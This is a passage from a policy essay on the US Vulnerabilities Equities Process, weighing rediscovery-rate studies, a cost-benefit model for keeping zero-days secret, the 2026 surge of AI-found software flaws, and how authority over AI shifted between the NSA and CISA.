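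Ablon (2017) explained in a conference talk how the researchers calculated the rediscovery figure. They chose an interval, such as a year, and counted what share of the group's flaws other people had found and made public by the end of it. They then removed those flaws, added the group's new discoveries, and counted again at the end of the next interval. The median share was 5.7 percent for one-year intervals and 0.87 percent for 90-day intervals. When they treated all 14 years as a single interval, the share was 40 percent.

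The 5.7 percent may be low even for this data. If flaws stay secret for 6.9 years on average and are exposed at a constant rate, about 13.5 percent should become public each year. The two figures may differ because the yearly results varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the median, and because the survival estimate uses only the 127 exploits with good dates.

The other study used public bug reports. In the original July summary, *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017), Schneier and two Harvard colleagues estimated that 15 to 20 percent of flaws are independently found at least twice within a year. People still repeat that figure, but the researchers lowered it in October. They had counted some pairs of reports in the database for Google's Chrome browser as independent discoveries, even though Google's own testing software had generated both or the same person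 had filed both.

After checking by hand, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, put the overall rediscovery rate at 12.7 percent, or 340 of 2,679 flaws. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox, 21.9 percent for Android and only 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, but the OpenSSL records list a single finder for Heartbleed, which two teams discovered within days of each other. Herr, Schneier and Morris also withdrew a thought experiment suggesting that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

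The two studies differ mainly because they counted different things. RAND looked at flaws that professionals had chosen because they were useful in attacks, most of them in closed-source products such as Windows. It counted a rediscovery only when the flaw became public, so it missed anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues looked at serious flaws in open-source software reported to the makers, and counted any second finder. Their count effectively stopped once a patch came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw the maker has already fixed.

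Neither study measured how often an enemy finds a flaw that the NSA holds. The Shadow Brokers leak is the closest thing to direct evidence. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found one of five serious flaws in the leak, but they warn against reading much into such a small sample.

Both sides could still cite the rediscovery estimates. Herr told CyberScoop in 2017 that with a rate as high as his, the government should keep fewer flaws secret or examine them more aggressively. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised the opposite possibility that, if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stock.

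### When does keeping a flaw pay?

Suppose that keeping a flaw for a year is worth *V* to the government. During that year a hostile party has a chance *r* of finding and using it, and the resulting attack would cost *L*. Keeping the flaw pays only if

*V* > *r* × *L*

or, put another way, if the loss is less than *V* ÷ *r*.

| Yearly chance *r* | Where the figure comes from | Keeping the flaw pays if the loss is below |
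|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart's median | 17.5 × *V* |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues' revised rate | 7.9 × *V* |
| 20% | Top of the July 2017 range | 5 × *V* |
| 50% | Hypothetical | 2 × *V* |

Two 2017 studies give rediscovery rates of 5.7 and 12.7 percent, and the choice between them can reverse a decision about disclosure. For example, a router flaw might yield intelligence worth $10 million a year and could cause $100 million in damage. The expected loss is $5.7 million at the lower rate, so the government should keep the flaw secret, but $12.7 million at the higher rate, so it should disclose.

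But the published rates are only stand-ins for *r*, because most people who report flaws to makers are not hostile. If one rediscoverer in four is an attacker, a rediscovery rate of 20 percent gives an *r* of 5 percent.

The model also leaves out the attacks that a patch can help cause. According to The Decoder, language models can now turn a patch into a working exploit in minutes. If *D* is the expected damage from such attacks, keeping the flaw secret is worthwhile when *V* > *r* × *L* − *D*. With *D* at $5 million, the router flaw is worth keeping secret even when *r* is 12.7 percent. But if the government will eventually disclose the flaw, secrecy only postpones that damage.

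Theft, by contrast, increases the risk of keeping a flaw secret. EternalBlue did its damage because someone stole it, and a board that considered only rediscovery would have underestimated the danger. A board should therefore add the chance of theft to *r*.

The risk of keeping a flaw secret also accumulates over time. At 5.7 percent a year, the chance that someone else finds it within seven years is about 34 percent, and at 20 percent a year it is about 79 percent. Each annual decision to keep the flaw secret can look reasonable even when the total risk is too high, particularly if the reviewers do not ask whether *r* has changed since the previous year.

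*L* is also hard to estimate, because it should include only the damage that fixing this flaw would prevent. If attackers have a dozen other ways into the same router, closing one prevents little damage. The agency that wants to keep the flaw secret receives *V*, while *L* falls on hospitals and businesses that have no say. That gives the agency a reason to estimate *V* generously, and is one of the better reasons for including an agency like CISA in the decision.

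### What the models found in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave selected organizations, but not the public, access to the model so they could search their own code and open-source software for flaws.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious.

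These are a company's figures about its own product, but public records are consistent with them. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large US firms that had early access to the model with Chinese and Russian technology firms that could not get it. The number of flaws disclosed by the firms with access more than doubled relative to the others. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reported that Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 in July 2025, and that Microsoft patched a record 622 in its July update.

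Daniel Stenberg ran Mythos on the code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and concluded that Mythos's results were no more advanced than those of existing tools, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

Duplicate discoveries matter more than the total number of reports when deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. Willy Tarreau, a software developer whose comment Willison (2026) reposted, wrote that the security list for the Linux kernel, the operating system's core, used to receive two or three reports a week. By early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. He said there were also daily cases of two people finding the same bug, which had "never happened before".

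In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list discussion, Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaws within the few days it took to fix them. Bagnall (2026) estimated there that Samba, a file-sharing program, receives duplicate reports for maybe a third of its valid security bugs. Another contributor argued that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

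The kernel developers more or less adopted that view. In their new documentation, they write that AI-found bugs surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. They now tell people to report such bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. If an AI-found kernel bug is not worth hiding for a week while someone writes a patch, it is hard to see how an agency could expect to keep it secret for a year.

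### Do different models find the same flaws?

The developers' reports may exaggerate how much searches overlap in general, because they come from people who were often running the same tools on the same popular code. Results from controlled tests are more mixed.

In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 flaws that their company's AI system had found and asked ten cheap models to find them again. They told each model which files to examine but nothing about the flaw. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four attempts. Four different models with one attempt each found about 68, and all ten models together found 85. So cheap models can find most of these flaws, but each model misses some that another finds.

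The results depended heavily on the programming language. The typical model found 81 percent of the flaws in JavaScript, which runs on most websites, but only 31 percent of those in C. Much of the code in operating systems, encryption libraries and network equipment is written in C, and intelligence agencies presumably care a great deal about flaws there. The rediscovery rate for the flaws the board argues about may therefore be well below the rate for flaws in general. The task was also easier than a real search because the models were pointed to the right files.

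*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) describes a harder test on six flaws linked to Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found two of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 found one and the Chinese model Kimi K2 found none, even though the experimenters had again told them where to look. The test was in May, and newer models may well do better.

Even the same model can find different flaws when it scans the same code again. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned the same JavaScript code five times. When a model found a flaw that was on the reference list, it found it in all five scans 85 percent of the time. Only 14 percent of its other findings appeared in all five, though some of these other findings may have been false alarms. Anthropic also set 45 AI agents to work on 15 open-source projects, and PentesterLab (2026) reports "surprisingly little overlap" between what they found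 when coordinating and what separately assigned agents found.

Nearly everybody's model will find the easy flaws, but finding the harder ones depends on the model, the method and luck. If two thorough searches of the same code overlap very little, there must be many more flaws that neither has found. If an agency holds one of those, it may be a while before anyone else finds it.

### Is the second finder an enemy?

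The danger of keeping a flaw secret could grow quickly as more hostile groups search the product. Suppose each group has a 1 percent chance a year of finding the flaw, and the groups work independently. With six groups, the chance that at least one finds it in a year is about 6 percent, close to RAND's figure. The chance rises to 20 percent with 22 groups and 50 percent with 69. Groups that use the same model are not really independent, so the true rise would be slower.

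AI makes it easier to become one of those groups. The security company Forescout tested 50 models, including some from the criminal underground. In 2026, half could write a working exploit without help, whereas 93 percent had failed at writing exploits a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026). Resilient Cyber reports that Google's threat researchers have confirmed the first recorded case of attackers using a model to find and exploit a zero-day.

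So far, though, the figures on attacks do not show a surge. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI in the first half of 2026, and attackers had exploited 14 of them. CyberScoop notes that this rate, 1.3 percent, is similar to the rate for all flaws, but that it is too soon to assume the pattern will last. Mosk found that the share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds at the firms with access to Mythos, relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws at the firms with access did not change relative to large firms elsewhere, and defenders were finding many flaws that attackers had not exploited.

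This evidence is reassuring about disclosed flaws but less informative about retained ones, because an attacker who has secretly found the same flaw as the NSA appears in these statistics only after somebody catches the attack.

Friendly rediscovery is much better documented, and it affects the decision differently because the patch that follows ends the NSA's access and the public's exposure at about the same time. In the model, the benefit and the danger shrink in proportion, so friendly finders alone do not change whether *V* exceeds *r* × *L*, but they do lower the stakes. If a flaw is likely to last six months instead of seven years, disclosing it now gives up only six months of access and gains the public only six months of protection.

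### A board that meets once a month

The review process was built for far fewer flaws than AI can find. According to the leaked count from about 2015, the White House reviewed roughly 100 flaws in a year, or eight or nine at each monthly meeting. If agencies used models like Mythos and found just 1 percent as many serious flaws as Anthropic and its partners did in their first weeks, they would have a year's worth of cases almost at once.

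If the board spent ten minutes on each of a thousand disputed flaws a month, it would need 167 hours, or every working hour in the month. Most cases would not be disputed, and the board could approve those in batches. But someone at each agency would still have to read every submission within five business days to decide whether to object. Since the finder's recommendation stands when nobody objects, a large increase in submissions would give more influence to whichever agency writes the recommendations.

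The number of flaws agencies submitted in 2026 is not public. They may be submitting few, or they may be reporting most AI-found flaws directly to the makers, which would improve security more than any review.

In September 2026, Healey and Daniel called for "moving beyond" the VEP. They argue that AI will soon find so many flaws that the United States must change how it decides which ones to keep for offensive operations. They accept that governments will go on hacking to protect themselves, steal secrets and disrupt adversaries, and they describe the United States as one of the earliest and most prolific users of such methods. Daniel is a former chair of the board, so the criticism comes partly from an insider.

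The flood of bugs found by AI could justify two different reforms. If the problem is volume, the government needs a faster procedure but could keep the same share of flaws secret. If the problem is that adversaries rediscover the flaws it keeps, it should keep fewer of them, however quickly the board works. The evidence for the volume problem is stronger, at least for the software industry, while the evidence for hostile rediscovery is still mostly indirect.

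### Reasons to keep flaws anyway

The abundance of flaws can support either disclosure or secrecy. An agency that can find a replacement in a week gives up little by disclosing the flaw it has. But Ablon and Bogart pointed out in 2017 that if flaws are plentiful, fixing any one of them also does little for the public, because attackers can find another. Their argument is weakest for flaws that many models find easily, because attackers are most likely to have those already.

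Slow patching also complicates the choice. Many owners take months to install an update, and a disclosed flaw still works against them until they do. Disclosure therefore benefits the public less, but the NSA also loses less, because it can keep using the flaw against targets that haven't updated. It loses access mainly to targets that update promptly. Some of these will be the best-defended targets, which are often the ones an intelligence agency most needs a zero-day to reach.

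Disclosure can also overwhelm the people who fix flaws. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic expected more patches soon, but it acknowledged it was adding to an overloaded system. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), speakers complained of duplicates and false alarms and wanted more spending on fixing flaws relative to finding them. Larger companies seem to be coping better, since Mosk found that the firms with access to Mythos fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

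This justifies Anthropic pacing its reports, but it is a poor reason for the government to keep a flaw secret. The VEP produced 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023, while the US National Vulnerability Database recorded 45,207 flaws in the first seven months of 2026. A few dozen more reports, each confirmed by government specialists and perhaps sent with a suggested patch, would add little work. The objection would be stronger if the government started disclosing AI-found flaws by the thousand.

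Agencies could also replace some of the guesswork about rediscovery with a test. Before deciding to keep a flaw secret, they could run several freely downloadable models on the affected code, using their own machines to prevent leaks, and see whether any of them found it. Simecek and colleagues spent $66 on twelve rounds of searching with three cheap models, or about 70 cents for each of their 95 flaws. If a cheap model finds the flaw, the claim that "nobody but us" could find it is very hard to defend, and CISA could show the board that result instead of a prediction about foreign hackers. A miss would prove much less, because an attacker may have a better model or more patience.

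## Did CISA or the NSA gain more from the government's response to AI in 2026?

The NSA gained more authority over AI in 2026, while CISA ended the year with more work and fewer staff. The government had to decide who would use AI models that find software flaws, who would judge which models were dangerous, and who would organize the repairs. Many of these decisions were public or soon reached the press, whereas the Equities Review Board votes in secret. They are only indirect evidence about the VEP, since an agency could lose a dispute over AI policy and still win arguments about particular flaws. But many of the same departments took part, and a White House that prefers one agency's advice on AI may well prefer it on zero-days too.

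### Who had Mythos, and when

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company had been briefing CISA and the Commerce Department on the model's risks and benefits. A company official would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute at the time. The company had refused to remove safeguards against using its AI for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic's Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). In February the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it had previously reserved for foreign companies suspected of helping spies. A judge blocked the designation in March.

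The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but it used the model anyway. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported this later in April, citing two sources. The agency was one of about 40 recipients, only 12 of which Anthropic had named. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with Mythos, though most other recipients were scanning their own systems for flaws. The same month, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that CISA, a civilian agency, was not among the recipients.

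In early June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offense. According to the summary in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026), Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help it use the model for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. TechSpot noted that nobody had established whether the engineers were helping with live hacking or whether the NSA was using the model in active campaigns.

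If the NSA uses Mythos to plan break-ins, it will probably find zero-days, which the Charter would require it to submit unless an exception applied. No public source shows whether it has found or submitted any.

CISA got access to Mythos in June. On 11 June, Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026) reported that officials had discussed making CISA the hub for scanning federal networks with Mythos, and that a White House official called CISA's access "imminent". Six days later, DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the agency had received it about a week earlier but still had no clear guidance from the White House. CISA was therefore at least about six weeks behind the NSA.

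Other civilian agencies were also waiting for guidance. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Washington Technology, 2026) cites five people who said the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, had not properly briefed federal technology chiefs on plans for the model. Intelligence agencies already had the model by then.

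By early July, CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which tests the security of other agencies, was using Mythos to scan the government's code. Two of Reuters' sources said the team had already found many flaws, but Reuters could not learn how serious they were or how much code the team had scanned.

Meanwhile, parts of the NSA had lost access to a newer version. In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company pulled back its most advanced models, including Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose it, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements. The Economist's defense editor cited an unnamed official who said the NSA's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had also lost Mythos.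 A week later the government let Anthropic restore the model to selected organizations (Moon, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026).

### Which choices were the government's?

Anthropic decided who received Mythos Preview in April, so CISA's absence from the list is weak evidence that the government preferred the NSA. CISA may not have pressed for access, and Axios could not tell whether turmoil at CISA had slowed it down. The NSA got the model while its own department was trying to cut Anthropic off, so its access doesn't show coordinated official support.

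In April, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials negotiating wider civilian access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the Treasury was negotiating its own access. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organizations. It cited security concerns and limited computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Next Web suspected the government of trying to keep the model's abilities for itself through the NSA. That is possible, but the security concern was not just a pretext, because a breach had already shown how hard it was to control who used the model.

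In an executive order of 2 June, the president told CISA to help civilian agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, of 5 June, directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The national security agencies thus got the firmer promise of access. But the export controls show that the White House was also willing to disrupt the NSA's work when it had other concerns.

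### Executive Order 14409, role by role

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work like this:

| Task | Who leads or decides | NSA's role | CISA's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect civilian federal networks | Homeland Security, through CISA | None named | Issues binding directives |
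| Widen access to defensive tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | None named | Leads |
| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Consulted | Consulted |
| Look for grant money for AI flaw detection | Office of Management and Budget | None named | Coordinates |
| Develop classified tests of AI models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Joint | Joint |
| Decide which models are covered frontier models | NSA director | Decides | Consulted |
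| Design a voluntary framework for developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Joint | Joint |

A covered frontier model is one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold based on the classified tests. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then together choose which partners get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

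Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasizes that an intelligence agency makes the final designation, rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also describes the NSA as leading the group that develops the tests. However, the order itself lists the Treasury first and assigns that work to the three agencies jointly. The NSA's director has sole authority only over the designation.

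Still, CISA's formal position is weaker under the order than in the VEP, where its department can vote and appeal. The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, and the order requires only that CISA be among those consulted. If CISA thinks a new model could help criminals shut down hospitals, and the director thinks the model falls short of the threshold, CISA can object, but the order gives it no vote or right to appeal.

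There is a practical case for this arrangement. The NSA knows how attacks work from carrying them out, and it had been using Mythos for weeks before CISA had access. The designation is also supposed to be a technical judgment about what a model can do, a narrower question than whether to disclose a flaw.

During the 30-day window, an agency with early access to a powerful model could use it to look for flaws in other companies' software before those companies could use it themselves. The order does not specify what should happen to those flaws. The Charter presumably applies, so the agency would have to submit any zero-day it found. But the Charter has an exception for partner agreements, and the order allows nondisclosure requirements on the government's access, which might fall under that exception. Those requirements are probably meant to protect secrets about the model, not flaws in a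 product like Windows, but no public rule settles this.

CISA quickly used the authority it did receive. It had 30 days to issue directives for civilian networks and released one on 10 June, eight days after the president signed the order.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The framework for developers was due on 1 August. White House staff went over it with the industry on 4 August, and Axios's *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said the administration did not plan to publish it. Only participating companies would see the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. In June, *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, had also cited reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, had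 been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reported that the framework covers only closed models, not those whose weights anyone can download. The White House had put no single agency in charge. Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work together, so neither the NSA nor CISA led it.

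The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the review is too short to find the risks. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies could not realistically refuse once the White House decided a model was a national security risk. Events in June support her view. The Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and at the end of the month the government got OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, with officials approving access case by case.

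The secrecy also hides CISA's influence. The public would not know if its staff had persuaded the others to lower the threshold or to put water utilities on the list of early partners.

### What Gold Eagle does

The White House launched the clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). That was 12 days after the order's deadline, though the system was already running by then.

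Gold Eagle is supposed to coordinate scanning so that organizations do not duplicate work, confirm which flaws are real, decide which matter most and help distribute patches. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said it had begun taking in and ranking flaws from across industries. In the same statement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department includes the NSA, promised to "relentlessly patch vulnerabilities".

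Accounts differ a little on who runs the clearinghouse. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September legal briefing, says the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it together. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that CISA and the Treasury launched software in August to screen and organize incoming reports. The order provided only for consultation with CISA, so the agency seems to have a larger role in practice than the order gave it.

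CISA loses status because the Treasury has the lead, but this is not a victory for the agencies that want to keep flaws secret, since the Treasury is one of CISA's likelier allies on the review board.

Experts had several doubts about Gold Eagle. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reported that its success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) noted that the announcement left unclear how companies would join, how the government would protect sensitive information about flaws, and how the system would fit with existing programs. One of those programs is CISA's coordinated disclosure service, and a researcher who finds a new flaw might not know whether to contact that service or Gold Eagle.

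The clearinghouse's funding is also in doubt. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in fiscal 2027. The Service also warned that collecting so much sensitive data in federal systems could attract attackers. A list of unpatched flaws from across American industry would be valuable to them, and the theft of the NSA's tools in the last decade shows how much damage one leak can do.

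### Could spies use what Gold Eagle collects?

Neither the executive order nor the launch statement mentions the VEP, and no public rule appears to connect it with Gold Eagle. How the Charter applies therefore has to be inferred from its text, and depends on who found a given flaw and who knows about it.

When a bank reports a flaw in its accounting software to Gold Eagle, for example, the Charter exempts the report from review if the government intends to pass it quickly to the software's maker.

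When a maker reports a flaw that it has not yet fixed, the flaw falls outside the VEP because the maker already knows about it. If the NSA learned about the flaw through Gold Eagle, the agency could use it against foreign targets until the patch came out, and no other agency would have a say under the VEP. Nothing public suggests that the NSA has done this, and the clearinghouse may have internal rules against it. But the order gives the NSA a consulting role without limiting what it may do with the information, and a company that noticed this might hesitate to report anything.

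A published promise that no agency will use Gold Eagle's reports for hacking would address this. The NSA would lose some short-lived opportunities, but wary companies might submit more reports.

The clearinghouse may also find flaws itself, since the order directs it to "discover" them as well as receive them. The exemption for outsiders' reports would not clearly cover flaws the government found itself. Read literally, the Charter would require a participating agency to submit such a flaw for review, even if everyone involved wanted to tell the maker the same day. Officials probably have some way around this, because a board that meets monthly could not keep up with a system built for speed.

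### CISA's people and money

CISA took on this work after losing roughly a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). President Trump's budget for fiscal 2027 proposed cutting as much as $707 million more and as many as 766 full-time positions, about another quarter of the staff.

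The two staffing figures should not be added together. The first counts people who have left, while the second is a proposal that needs Congress's approval, and some of the 766 positions may already be empty. CISA also showed signs of changing course. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles.

CISA's loss of leaders may matter as much as the numbers. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called CISA "in tatters" and wrote that the administration had forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials. The Senate had not confirmed a director since Trump took office, and the agency had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. Andersen told lawmakers in April that resources were "more limited than I would like".

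Part of the reason seems to be personal. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. If so, better arguments about protecting routers or hospitals would do little to improve CISA's standing with him.

Michael Daniel, who used to chair the Equities Review Board, told Axios that CISA would normally help policymakers understand how threats are changing and how industry is responding, but that it now lacked "the bench strength" to do so. He was talking about AI policy, but the board needs the same expertise. For example, it may need a specialist to estimate how many water plants use a vulnerable pump controller, and CISA is less able to provide that help when specialists leave. There is no public evidence that CISA has missed a deadline or dropped an objection for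 lack of staff, though it would be surprising if staff losses this large had no effect.

### Three more shifts in authority

On 12 June Trump signed a memorandum on national security systems, the networks that the NSA already helped protect. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that it put the NSA's director "in a strengthened role". The director can issue emergency directives that require agencies to protect these systems, much as CISA can for civilian ones.

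The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) makes the NSA's gain look smaller. It refers to emergency directives that the NSA already had, so that power does not seem to be new. It also transfers any of the NSA's standing directives worth keeping to the Committee on National Security Systems, after which the NSA is to withdraw its own versions. The NSA is one of the committee's four members, while CISA's director is one of several officials who may recommend an adviser to it. The NSA also supplies staff for the committee's secretariat, as it runs the VEP's, but the Pentagon's chief information officer oversees the committee's secretariat staff.

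A second memorandum, issued in August, could affect the review board more directly. It lets federal law enforcement use cyber tools to disrupt foreign criminal groups that attack Americans. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a national coordination center will run the operations under two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security.

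CISA already shares Homeland Security's seat on the board with the Secret Service, and the department now also helps direct hacking operations abroad. Many of these operations might need only stolen passwords or publicly known flaws, and the White House's summary does not mention zero-days. But if the center wants to keep a flaw that CISA wants fixed, CISA will face another rival inside its own department.

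On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, will lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said it would consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and critical infrastructure providers, among others (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

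Clayton oversees the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, so his appointment to lead the task force is a sign that intelligence officials influence the president on AI. It is only a modest sign, because Clayton was new to the intelligence community, with a Senate confirmation hearing only in July, and his office coordinates spy agencies but does little hacking itself. The appointment is a clearer sign that CISA lacks that influence, because the task force will consult the companies CISA exists to protect, yet Trump chose neither CISA nor its parent department to lead it.

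### Sidelined, or given new work?

The case that the government sidelined CISA rests on the staff cuts, the late access to Mythos and accounts from people who watched the policy take shape. One industry source told Axios the agency was "at the table, not in the game". Another said Andersen had joined early calls with technology leaders about the new models but had had little influence on the process. Suzanne Spaulding, who led the office that became CISA, said the agency should be helping to write the plan rather than waiting for orders.

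Most of those accounts date from May, before CISA had Mythos, the president signed the order or Gold Eagle existed. Several came from anonymous sources or former officials who wanted the agency to have a larger role. Since then, CISA has issued a directive for civilian networks, audited government code with one of the strongest models and helped build the software that sorts Gold Eagle's reports. Some experts told Axios that CISA had not been very effective at protecting critical infrastructure even before the cuts, so its earlier influence is easy to exaggerate.

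Both accounts are largely right, because they measure different things. CISA carries out much of the defensive work, but others decide what that work will be. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, the Treasury leads the clearinghouse, and Cairncross's office coordinates much of the rest. There is little public evidence that any decision in 2026 would have been different without CISA, while at least one decision was formally the NSA's own.

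The work could still give CISA some influence over whether flaws are disclosed. CISA has probably seldom submitted flaws to the board, but it now has its own tool for finding them. Many of the flaws it finds will be in code the government wrote for itself, which the Charter may not cover, but government programs also contain commercial and open-source components. If the team finds a zero-day in one of those components, CISA makes the first recommendation, and any agency that wants to keep the flaw secret has to object.

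## Which designs would give the defensive side more weight?

CISA would gain most from rules that change what happens when agencies disagree. Most published proposals instead change who manages the process, what the public learns about it, or which flaws it covers. Some of these would help. But the best-known proposal, a 2017 bill to make Homeland Security the chair, might have left the department with fewer regular allies than it has now. Britain gives the head of its defensive center the final say in nearly all cases, even though the center is part of a spy agency.

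### Who should keep the files?

Schwartz and Knake wrote their 2016 proposals for the last months of the Obama administration. They wanted the Department of Homeland Security to take over the secretariat, while the board would still decide whether to disclose flaws. CyberScoop overstated the change when it reported that they wanted the department, rather than the NSA, to be "in charge of deciding."

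Moving the secretariat from the NSA to Homeland Security would take the jobs of circulating submissions and writing the annual report away from an agency that wants to keep flaws secret. Homeland Security would gain no votes, but it could record when each flaw was discovered, notice late submissions and make sure that disputed cases reached the next meeting.

The intelligence agencies could reasonably object that the department would hold a complete archive of their most valuable secrets. Board members already receive the submissions, but keeping a full set in one more place would increase the risk of theft, and even the NSA failed to protect its own tools. Schwartz and Knake chose the department partly for its "strong capability in vulnerability research", but that argument is weaker now that CISA has lost about a third of its staff. Giving the job to the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate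 would be easier and would roughly restore the 2010 arrangement, though the directorate's staff would still answer to the NSA's director.

Schwartz and Knake also wanted a presidential executive order, because the 2010 policy was only an agreement among agencies, which faced few consequences for ignoring it. The Charter later met several of their other requests, including public criteria and regular reviews of retained flaws, but it isn't an executive order. An order would make it harder for agencies to let the process lapse, as they did after 2010, but a president who wanted to keep more flaws could revoke it.

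### The PATCH Act

Five days after WannaCry, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Blake Farenthold, a Republican, introduced a bill to put the process into law. The *Protecting Our Ability to Counter Hacking Act of 2017* (U.S. Congress, 2017), or PATCH Act, would have made the Secretary of Homeland Security or a designee the chair of a new review board. The department would also have forwarded every disclosure to the product's maker, whichever agency had found the flaw.

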